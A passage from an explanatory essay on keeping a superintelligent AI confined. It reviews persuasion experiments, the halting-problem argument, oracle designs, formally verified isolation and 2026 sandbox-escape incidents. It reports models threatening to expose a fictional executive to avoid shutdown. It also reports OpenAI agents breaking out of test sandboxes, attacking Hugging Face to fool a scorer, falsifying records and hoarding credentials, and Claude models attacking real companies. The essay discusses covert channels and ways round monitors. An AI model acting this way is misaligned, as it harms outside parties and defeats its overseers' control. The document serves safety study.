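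The covert version did badly partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it do so. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who did receive its arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The covert group was also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and to say that it was trying to persuade them, and was less willing to keep using it.

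A boxed AI would not have to wait for a natural opening to discuss its release, because its keepers' job is to decide whether to release it. They would also be suspicious from the start for the same reason. The experiment is evidence against the idea that an AI could gradually persuade a keeper through passing remarks over several weeks, at least if the AI has today's abilities and is instructed to be discreet. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that an AI could succeed by arguing openly for its release.

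### People who took an AI's side

In two well-known cases, people took up an AI's cause although no experimenter had told it to persuade them.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. According to Bloomberg (2022), he said he reached this conclusion "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist", and he went public after Google had put him on paid leave for sharing confidential information. AI researchers overwhelmingly rejected his claim (Kahn 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*). Google also complained that he had tried to hire a lawyer. Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked him to find one and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

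If Google's account is right, an employee broke a duty for the sake of an AI far weaker than today's, which makes this the closest real case to the human route. But it involves one person in a very large company, and he gave away information about LaMDA rather than giving it access to the outside world.

The other case involved many more people. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 of their posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and about 13% described depending on it for work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon replied "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Willison 2025), and the company brought the model back for paying users.

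OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and this time did not reverse its decision. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but the protest continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the eight months to March 2026. In October one supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In the thought experiment's terms, this was a request to open the box, because anyone with suitable computers could then run the model and nobody could recall it.

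*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. GPT-4o needed no goals of its own for this to happen. OpenAI (2026) also gave the more practical explanation that some users had told the company they needed more time to move their work to another model. OpenAI's first attempt to resist user opposition lasted only days. Both explanations matter for a box because a company that confines a popular AI has to resist its customers as well as the AI.

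### Threats against a fictional executive

AI systems can also pressure people with threats. In 2025, Anthropic published a test in which AI models worked as email agents at an invented company and learned that an executive planned to shut them down. Models from several developers threatened to reveal something private about him, and some did so in most runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced.

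Anthropic reported in May 2026 that teaching older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but did not help on separate audits. A good score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere.

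The executive did not exist, so the test measured what the models were prepared to do and not whether a real person would have given in. But it does expose a gap in the other evidence, because the role-plays forbid real threats and the persuasion experiments did not use them. Neither shows how well a gatekeeper would hold out against one. A sensible project would make sure the AI knows nothing about its keepers that it could use against them.

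### How a gatekeeper differs from a survey participant

Suppose that a keeper's willingness to open the box is measured on an invented scale from 0 to 100, and that the keeper opens it at anything above 50. A push of 14 points, about what the AI managed on policy questions, would move a keeper from 45 to 59 and get the box opened, but it would move a keeper who started at 5 only to 19. An average effect on opinions therefore can't be turned into a chance of escape without knowing where the keepers start. Trained keepers should start low, whereas most participants in these experiments had no reason to resist, since they broke no promise by changing their minds about housing policy or giving away 20 pence of a bonus.

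Keepers would also know that the AI might try to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice before they talked to an AI. It warned that such systems can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made little difference.

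People who had read a warning of a few sentences still moved about half as far as those who hadn't. Weeks of training might protect people much more, but the gatekeepers in the role-plays were better warned than anyone in these experiments, and some of them still let the AI out.

Averages also hide differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message from an AI. In a group of 84 people, 44 shifted by only about 4 points out of 100 on average. The other 40 shifted by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The average for all 84 was about 23 points, but hardly anyone shifted by close to that amount.

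If the people who barely changed their views were resistant to persuasion in general, a project could test candidates and hire only the resistant ones. But they may just have cared more about the subject they happened to get, and would have changed their views more on another. Each person took part in only one conversation, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations, though finding out which is right would not be very hard.

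Other differences favour the AI. Most of these conversations lasted less than 15 minutes, while a keeper might talk to the same AI every day for a year. The AI would also know far more about its keeper than these systems knew about strangers, although it is unclear how much that helps, since studies of personalised messages have produced conflicting results. The models in the experiments were far from superintelligent, and developers have already released more capable ones.

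### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would count how often people break a duty. The gatekeepers would be people used to refusing requests, such as security staff, who had been trained for this job and fully warned about the AI. They would guard something of real value and would lose something themselves if they wrongly released the AI. In some cases release would be the right decision, because otherwise anyone could pass by refusing everything. Researchers would count both wrongful releases and wrongful refusals.

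Some gatekeepers break rules without any encouragement, so to measure the AI's effect, researchers would randomly assign gatekeepers to an AI that is trying to get out, an AI that is not, or a skilled human persuader. They could also randomly assign each gatekeeper a safeguard, such as a delay, a second signature or a limit on message length.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested a Google AI model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so checking a boxed AI's conversations for manipulation would not be enough to tell whether it was influencing its guards. The results also differed between countries and between questions of policy, finance and health, and they may not apply to people guarding a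 boxed AI.

The test would have to be large. If each gatekeeper gives in with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* gatekeepers does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a perfect result would leave plausible:

| Gatekeepers tested, none of whom gives in | Highest plausible rate of giving in (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

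Even a 0.1% chance of release per conversation would make a release more likely than not over a thousand independent conversations. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take more trained gatekeepers than most projects could find, but a few dozen would be enough to show that it is high if a third of them gave in.

Ethics limits how realistic the test can be. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot justify causing real harm to the people they study. Gatekeepers would therefore have to guard something everyone could bear to lose, or believe in a danger that did not exist. People may well be more careful when the danger is real, but they may also be more frightened, and an AI could exploit that fear.

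Secrecy is easier to handle in these experiments than it was in the role-plays. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and 24 sample conversations. They withheld the other conversations, which often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive AI. Other researchers can still check the numbers without reading the withheld conversations. Researchers could handle a test of gatekeepers the same way, but its result would hold only for the AI tested, so they would have to repeat it for each more capable model.

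## Whether a useful box can be proved safe

However many gatekeepers researchers test, the results apply only to those gatekeepers and the AI they faced. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has thought of, so the keepers of a superintelligence would most like to have one. A well-known theorem is less of an obstacle to such a proof than it seems. Engineers have since proved useful properties of the box itself, though not of its human gatekeepers.

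### The halting argument

In 2016 the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containment is incomputable, meaning that no program could do it correctly in every case. They granted the keepers an exact definition of harm to people, already written in a programming language. The keepers then need two procedures. Harm(R, D) must always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether running program R on input D would harm anyone. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns "yes" and runs it if Harm returns "no".

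No test can determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm. This follows from a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and the *halting problem* is to determine which a given program will do. Running the program and watching it may not settle the question, since a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day. Turing and Church showed that no procedure gives the right answer for every program. If one did, somebody could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "stops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

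Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect Harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I. You want to know whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody. If T ever finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do something harmful.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer tells you whether T halts.
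5. No procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example. A short program checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. If it finds one that is not, it opens a safe that should stay shut. The program is therefore safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every such number is the sum of two primes, is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program would pass any test of reasonable length, but a checker could certify it only by proving the conjecture. Even then, there would be no single method for certifying all the other safe programs like it.

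Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, that its input (the state of the world) may contain any program, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. It follows that no procedure can decide for every input whether the superintelligence will do harm. But this argument does not require the machine to be intelligent. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, so the theorem would apply equally to one connected to dangerous equipment.

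Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about machines that learn. That doubt is reasonable, but the theorem does not strengthen it.

### What the theorem leaves open

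The theorem concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, and keepers don't need one that general. People can still prove things about particular programs. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, grants that a fixed noughts-and-crosses program is easy to verify.

Harder cases can also be solved one at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the tiny abstract machines that write the most symbols before stopping. At the time of their paper, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although no general method exists for machines of every size.

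*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build an AI from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of building an arbitrary AI and then trying to check it. Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected to this kind of plan because verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and they did not think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could be so restricted. They may well be right about the AI, but developers can verify the box instead, as Moon and Varshney did with the software around an AI.

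Keepers may also refuse any program they cannot classify as harmless or harmful. The 2016 argument requires Control to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. Without the first requirement, a safe checker is easy to design, because it can permit only the programs it can prove harmless.

Pérez-Acle shows that for any rulebook that never permits a harmful program, there is a harmless program of about the same length as the rulebook that it does not permit. This program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook did permit it, the program would find that evidence and open the safe, which would make it harmful. Since the rulebook never permits harmful programs, no such evidence exists, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut.

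In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, this kind of trouble was not typical, and came from programs built to cause it. A superintelligence could build such programs too. But if the checker permits only what it can prove safe, the most a superintelligence could do is make it refuse. The keepers would lose some useful work, but nothing would get out.

The keepers can find out whether a program does harm in its first hour by running it in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program could run the checker on itself and still have time within the hour to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle somebody could go through every state a program can reach. But even 300 bits of memory, which hold fewer than 40 letters of text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰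 states, too many to check in practice.

Melo and colleagues describe a less demanding method that checks each answer instead of the AI. The AI has to stop after a fixed number of steps, a "judge" program examines its answer, and a harmless standard reply replaces anything the judge rejects. They concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For a boxed oracle, the judge would have to detect any text that could lead a keeper to open the box.

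If a box has no output, its keepers don't need to check whether the program inside is safe. The 2016 proof assumes that the program can take some harmful action, which it can't do in a perfectly sealed box. But Chalmers called such a box "pointless", so the practical problem is how much output the keepers can allow before they need to predict how it will affect them.

### Two oracles for keepers who expect the worst

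In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two oracles that fall between a sealed box and an open conversation. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would get it released. They also assume that the box has no other leaks and that the AI acts to maximize a numerical reward.

Their *counterfactual oracle* answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. It works like this:

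1. The keepers ask for a prediction of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. In a small share of cases, chosen by chance, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic scorer keeps a copy, waits three months and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. In all other cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

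The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

Here I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a score that is highest, on average, when *o* is the oracle's honest best estimate. One such score is −(F − *o*)², which gives −4 for an error of 2 and −100 for an error of 10.

If erasures happen 1% of the time, an answer written to manipulate its readers can affect them only in the other 99% of cases, where the reward is zero whatever they do. In the 1% of cases where the oracle can earn a reward, such an answer would probably score worse than an honest one. As long as the oracle cannot tell in advance which case it is in, it does best by answering honestly.

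To keep this safety, the keepers can ask only questions whose answers an automatic system can score later. If they want to know whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

The predictions also describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Whenever people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have made 6, and was predicted to make 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased, but not when people read them.

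Their *low-bandwidth oracle* picks its answer from a short list, after people have made sure that no answer on the list could lead to its release. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice among eight carries at most 3 bits (2³ = 8). It is hard to see how anyone could persuade a keeper to release it with 3 bits.

But several short answers can together carry a longer message. Ten such answers carry up to 30 bits, enough to pick out one of about a billion sequences. The reward for each question must therefore depend on that question alone. Otherwise, the oracle might gain by spreading a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless.

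Using several oracles raises the same difficulty. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the keepers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask each of two oracles for half the answer, but only if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second.

A count of bits also leaves out how much each bit matters. A single "yes" could be disastrous if the question was whether to switch on a machine that the AI had designed. If the AI helped to write the list of options, they might contain a much longer message, so people have to write the list without its help. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves warn about questions where naming an outcome can make it likely, as with a widely read share tip.

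A better use would be to have the oracle pick the most promising project from a list of research proposals. The keepers would fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

| | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | As long as the keepers like | 3 bits for a list of eight |
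| Protection against manipulation | The oracle earns nothing from answers that people read | The list contains no answer that leads to release |
| Suitable questions | A machine can score the answer later, although nobody has read it | People can write out the options in advance |
| Further assumptions | Nobody can tamper with the scoring, and no other oracle answers the same question after an erasure | People have judged every option correctly, and answers cannot combine into a dangerous message |

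The biggest assumption behind the counterfactual oracle is that the AI acts to maximise this reward. Training might produce an AI with some other goal, such as changing something in the outside world, and that AI could have reason to manipulate readers even when it gets no reward for doing so. A short list of permitted answers gives better protection against this, because the AI cannot give an answer outside the list, whatever its goal. A patient AI could still work towards its goal by combining its answers over many questions.

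### What a machine-checked proof of isolation covers

Both oracles need a box that leaks nothing except the answers. Engineers can now prove part of this through *formal verification*, in which they state mathematically what a program must do and prove that it does so for every possible input. A second program checks each step of the proof.

The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls what other programs on a computer can reach. According to the seL4 project, its proofs show that a program running on the kernel cannot change data, interfere with other programs' resources or learn their information without permission. This does not conflict with the halting theorem, because the kernel blocks forbidden access when it is attempted, so nobody has to predict what the confined program will do.

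Nobody has found a functional error in seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since its developers completed the main proof in 2009, though they have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. By comparison, Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux, the kernel that many ordinary sandboxes rely on, that went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

seL4 is no longer a rarity. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, lists isolation proofs for several other systems, and Amazon now uses one commercially. Its Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart when they share a physical computer. The models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced them, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026.

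The definition of secrecy in this proof rules out inferring private information as well as reading it directly. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains this with two machines that differ only in a private value. An outside observer, who sees only their public values, cannot tell them apart. If each machine then runs a program that sets the public value to 1 when the private value is 1, the public values may differ, and the observer can learn something private without reading it. The proof has to show that no step makes two such machines distinguishable, except where the rules allow information out. So far it covers the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

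AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a kernel of 6,657 lines. This took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of proof, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the formal description of the processor that the proof relied on. A separate program checked the proofs, so they did not need to read them, but they did need to be sure that the theorem was the one they wanted. Their theorem does not rule out one program leaking data to another.

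*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) goes further and assumes that the AI agents writing the code and proofs might cheat. It still relies on people to review the specifications, and its safeguards would not stop an agent that deliberately disabled them. In principle, keepers could accept a superintelligence's proof about its own box if the checker ran somewhere the superintelligence could not interfere with it and people understood exactly what had been proved.

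All of these proofs rest on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out for its own case with unusual frankness. The gaps are of a few general kinds:

| What the proof assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as the mathematical model describes | A chip is faulty, somebody has tampered with it, or the model contains an error |
| The model includes every channel | Information leaks through something left out, such as timing |
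| The system starts and runs in the right configuration | Somebody grants a program access that it should not have |
| The specification states what people want | The software does exactly what they asked for, and they asked for the wrong thing |
| People use their own access properly | A keeper opens the box |

seL4's secrecy proof covers the places in the kernel where one program could leave information for another, but it doesn't cover timing. A program could still signal to another through how long its operations take, which is an example of Lampson's covert channel problem. Configuration mistakes are just as practical a problem, because even a flawless kernel enforces permissions that were set wrongly, and misconfigurations have let AI systems out of their test environments.

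Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured how well a verified kernel protects today's AI agents from attack. He gave each agent and each tool its own compartment, with permissions fixed before the system started. He tested the agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. Even when he let the attacker control an agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks.

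A kernel doesn't help against the remaining attacks. In Alhindi's example of an accounts office, one agent is allowed to approve payments, and no kernel can detect that the agent is approving a false invoice. A hidden instruction can also pass from one agent to the next in ordinary messages, each of which the rules allow.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem even covers unverified programs that run in a sandbox on their kernel. Such a program cannot corrupt the kernel, but it can print anything on the screen until the machine restarts. In the thought experiment, a keeper sits in front of that screen. Engineers could restrict the program to printing a number from one to eight, and could probably prove that the restriction held. They would still have no proof that the eight options were safe, or that the keeper would not do something foolish after reading the number.

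## Whether a confined system would try to leave

A proof that a box is secure matters most when the AI inside is trying to get out. The thought experiment assumes that it is, and the usual argument for this assumption is instrumental convergence. People could debate that argument only in the abstract until 2026, when AI agents got out of their test environments several times though nobody had asked them to. Investigators could read much of the reasoning the agents wrote down.

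### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument, and Bostrom later gave the thesis its name. Applied to a box, it runs like this:

1. The AI has a goal, and it chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance that goal.
2. Some means are useful for a great many goals. They include continuing to run, having more money, computing power and information, and being free from interference.
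3. A box restricts all of these.
4. So for many goals, the AI would do better outside the box, or with something it could get from outside.
5. A sufficiently intelligent AI will notice this.
6. So it will try to get out, unless something else outweighs the advantage.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrates step 2 with a machine told to fetch the coffee. It can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to value its own existence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that takes over all the world's computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over any computers, but Minsky's imagined machine could not reach its goal with the computers it had.

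That condition matters a great deal. Let *q* be the chance that the AI achieves its goal if it stays in the box, *r* the chance that it does so once outside, and *d* the chance that an attempt to leave fails and the keepers shut it down. An AI that cares only about its goal should try to leave when

(1 − *d*) × *r* > *q*

As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 95% chance of finishing its task inside the box and a 99% chance outside, and that one escape attempt in ten ends in shutdown. Trying to leave gives it a 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, chance of finishing, so it should stay. Now suppose the task is impossible inside the box. Trying to leave is then worthwhile even if nine attempts in ten end in shutdown and the AI has only a 5% chance of success outside, because a 0.5% chance is better than none. An AI that also counts leaving as bad in itself would need a larger advantage before it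 tried.

### The reply that nobody gave it a wish for freedom

Sceptics reply that an AI has no drive for freedom unless somebody gives it one. Animals struggle against confinement because ancestors that struggled left more descendants. AI systems have no such ancestors, and developers train them to carry out tasks. A chess program, for example, does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off mid-game. On this view, people who expect a boxed AI to want to escape are picturing a human prisoner, as Vinge asked his readers to do.

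Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an inborn urge, so this objection, though a good one against such an urge, doesn't apply to it. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them, and a system can have such a tendency without feeling any urge. Anthropic has seen its Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox, which requires no wish for freedom, and warns that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

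The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI would try to leave by default. Omohundro thought it would, unless somebody removed the tendency. Sceptics think somebody would have to add the tendency first, but developers might do that by accident. If they reward an AI for finishing tasks, they also reward whatever helped it finish, which will sometimes be getting past an obstacle they put there on purpose.

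It may be possible to remove an AI's tendency to escape. Russell and his collaborators showed that an AI that is unsure what a person wants, and believes the person knows better, will let the person switch it off. The same reasoning should apply to staying in a box, as long as the AI remains unsure.

### What each side should expect

Both sides expect a capable AI to leave if somebody tells it to. According to Futurism, a simulated user instructed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox. It succeeded, and a researcher learned of this from an unexpected email from the model. The result shows that the model was able to escape, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without the instruction. The model also ran on a different computer from the one it escaped, and it did not obtain its own weights.

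Both sides can also accept that an AI might leave because its assigned task led it out. They disagree about the rest of its behaviour:

| | If instrumental convergence is right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| When it leaves | Whenever the outside offers an advantage, and most often when it cannot finish inside | When its instructions or training direct it outside |
| What it collects there | Access and information with many possible uses | Only what the task needs |
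| How it treats its keepers | It hides its actions and avoids shutdown where that helps | It has no reason to do either |
| What happens when they tell it to stay in | It may look for a way round the instruction | It stays in |

An AI that breaks out to complete an assigned task therefore fits both views. The details of the 2026 incidents are more useful than the fact that they happened.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

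Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code to prove it succeeded. The agents worked in sandboxes cut off from the internet, except for an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards and intended to keep most agents isolated from one another.

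Both kinds of isolation failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found previously unknown flaws in the software service, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

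In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any exercise, but they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

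The agents were mostly stuck. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (about 22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. We would expect this from the inequality above when *q* is zero.

It would also be expected if training had taught the models never to give up, and there is some evidence for that. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. If so, the sceptics are right that somebody has to supply the tendency, but the developer did it unintentionally.

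The strongest evidence for instrumental convergence is that the agents sought more than their exercises required. Some stopped considering how to complete their own exercises and began to gather access, credentials and information that might help the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get a better internet connection, often because it might be useful rather than because they had a definite plan for it.

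The agents showed much less sign of a survival instinct. They recruited one another for experiments that risked ruining the volunteer's own exercise, and some volunteers ended their own runs to send back information about the scorer. This doesn't fit a desperate desire to survive, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, in which continuing to run is only a means to other goals. An agent whose exercise was already hopeless had little to lose by ending its run.

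Not every agent joined in. Some read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access, another vetoed the idea. These were exceptions, since more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was wrong and outside their task.

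OpenAI later tested how much the setting mattered. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A fixed desire to be free would presumably not vary so much, although a box still has to hold in the settings where the tendency is strongest.

### What OpenAI could have seen

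The agents' intentions were surprisingly easy to read. Like most current models, they wrote out their reasoning before acting, and many explicitly discussed whether their next step was allowed. OpenAI had automatic monitors for such reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

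Staff had also missed earlier chances. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team rebuilt the software service after an outage and erased the message board in the process, without realising what it was. Agents started a new one as soon as testing resumed.

The agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. At least a fifth of those the investigators sampled expressed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified output, all of it in small trials. The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the investigation with the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a person reading the falsified records would have been deceived too.

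The independent investigation was narrow. Investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on one week of activity. They did not examine what happened afterwards, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs the company had reviewed. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

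In all seven runs, a Claude model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target in an exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to defeat a barrier, these models came across a connection that people had left open. OpenAI has since reported that a misconfigured test at Irregular also connected its own models to the internet.

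| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
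| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, later recognised the target as real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this run less closely |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think everything they encountered was simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything from overseers, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task.

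The evidence for biased reasoning comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, with some of the information changed. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it still did much the same things. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model was evidently able to recognize this, but something about being in the middle of the task made it worse at doing so.

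Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added a different kind of evidence, clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised that the target was real, as a keeper would hope, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Sceptics can fairly cite these incidents as evidence for their view. The models did the exercise they had been given, though badly and dangerously, and Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing freedom. Anthropic similarly did not think that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop, and attacked outsiders only after it found no way to stop.

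Still, Mythos 5 also tried to get money for the next stage of its plan. It failed and found a cheaper way. The model had a very narrow goal, retrieving one piece of information, but it went looking for resources that nobody had mentioned, which is all that steps 1 to 4 of the argument require.

Anthropic built a replica of the situation to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is hard to say how much blame they would deserve in that case, or whether they would have judged the real internet as accurately.

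### Taking the real world for a simulation

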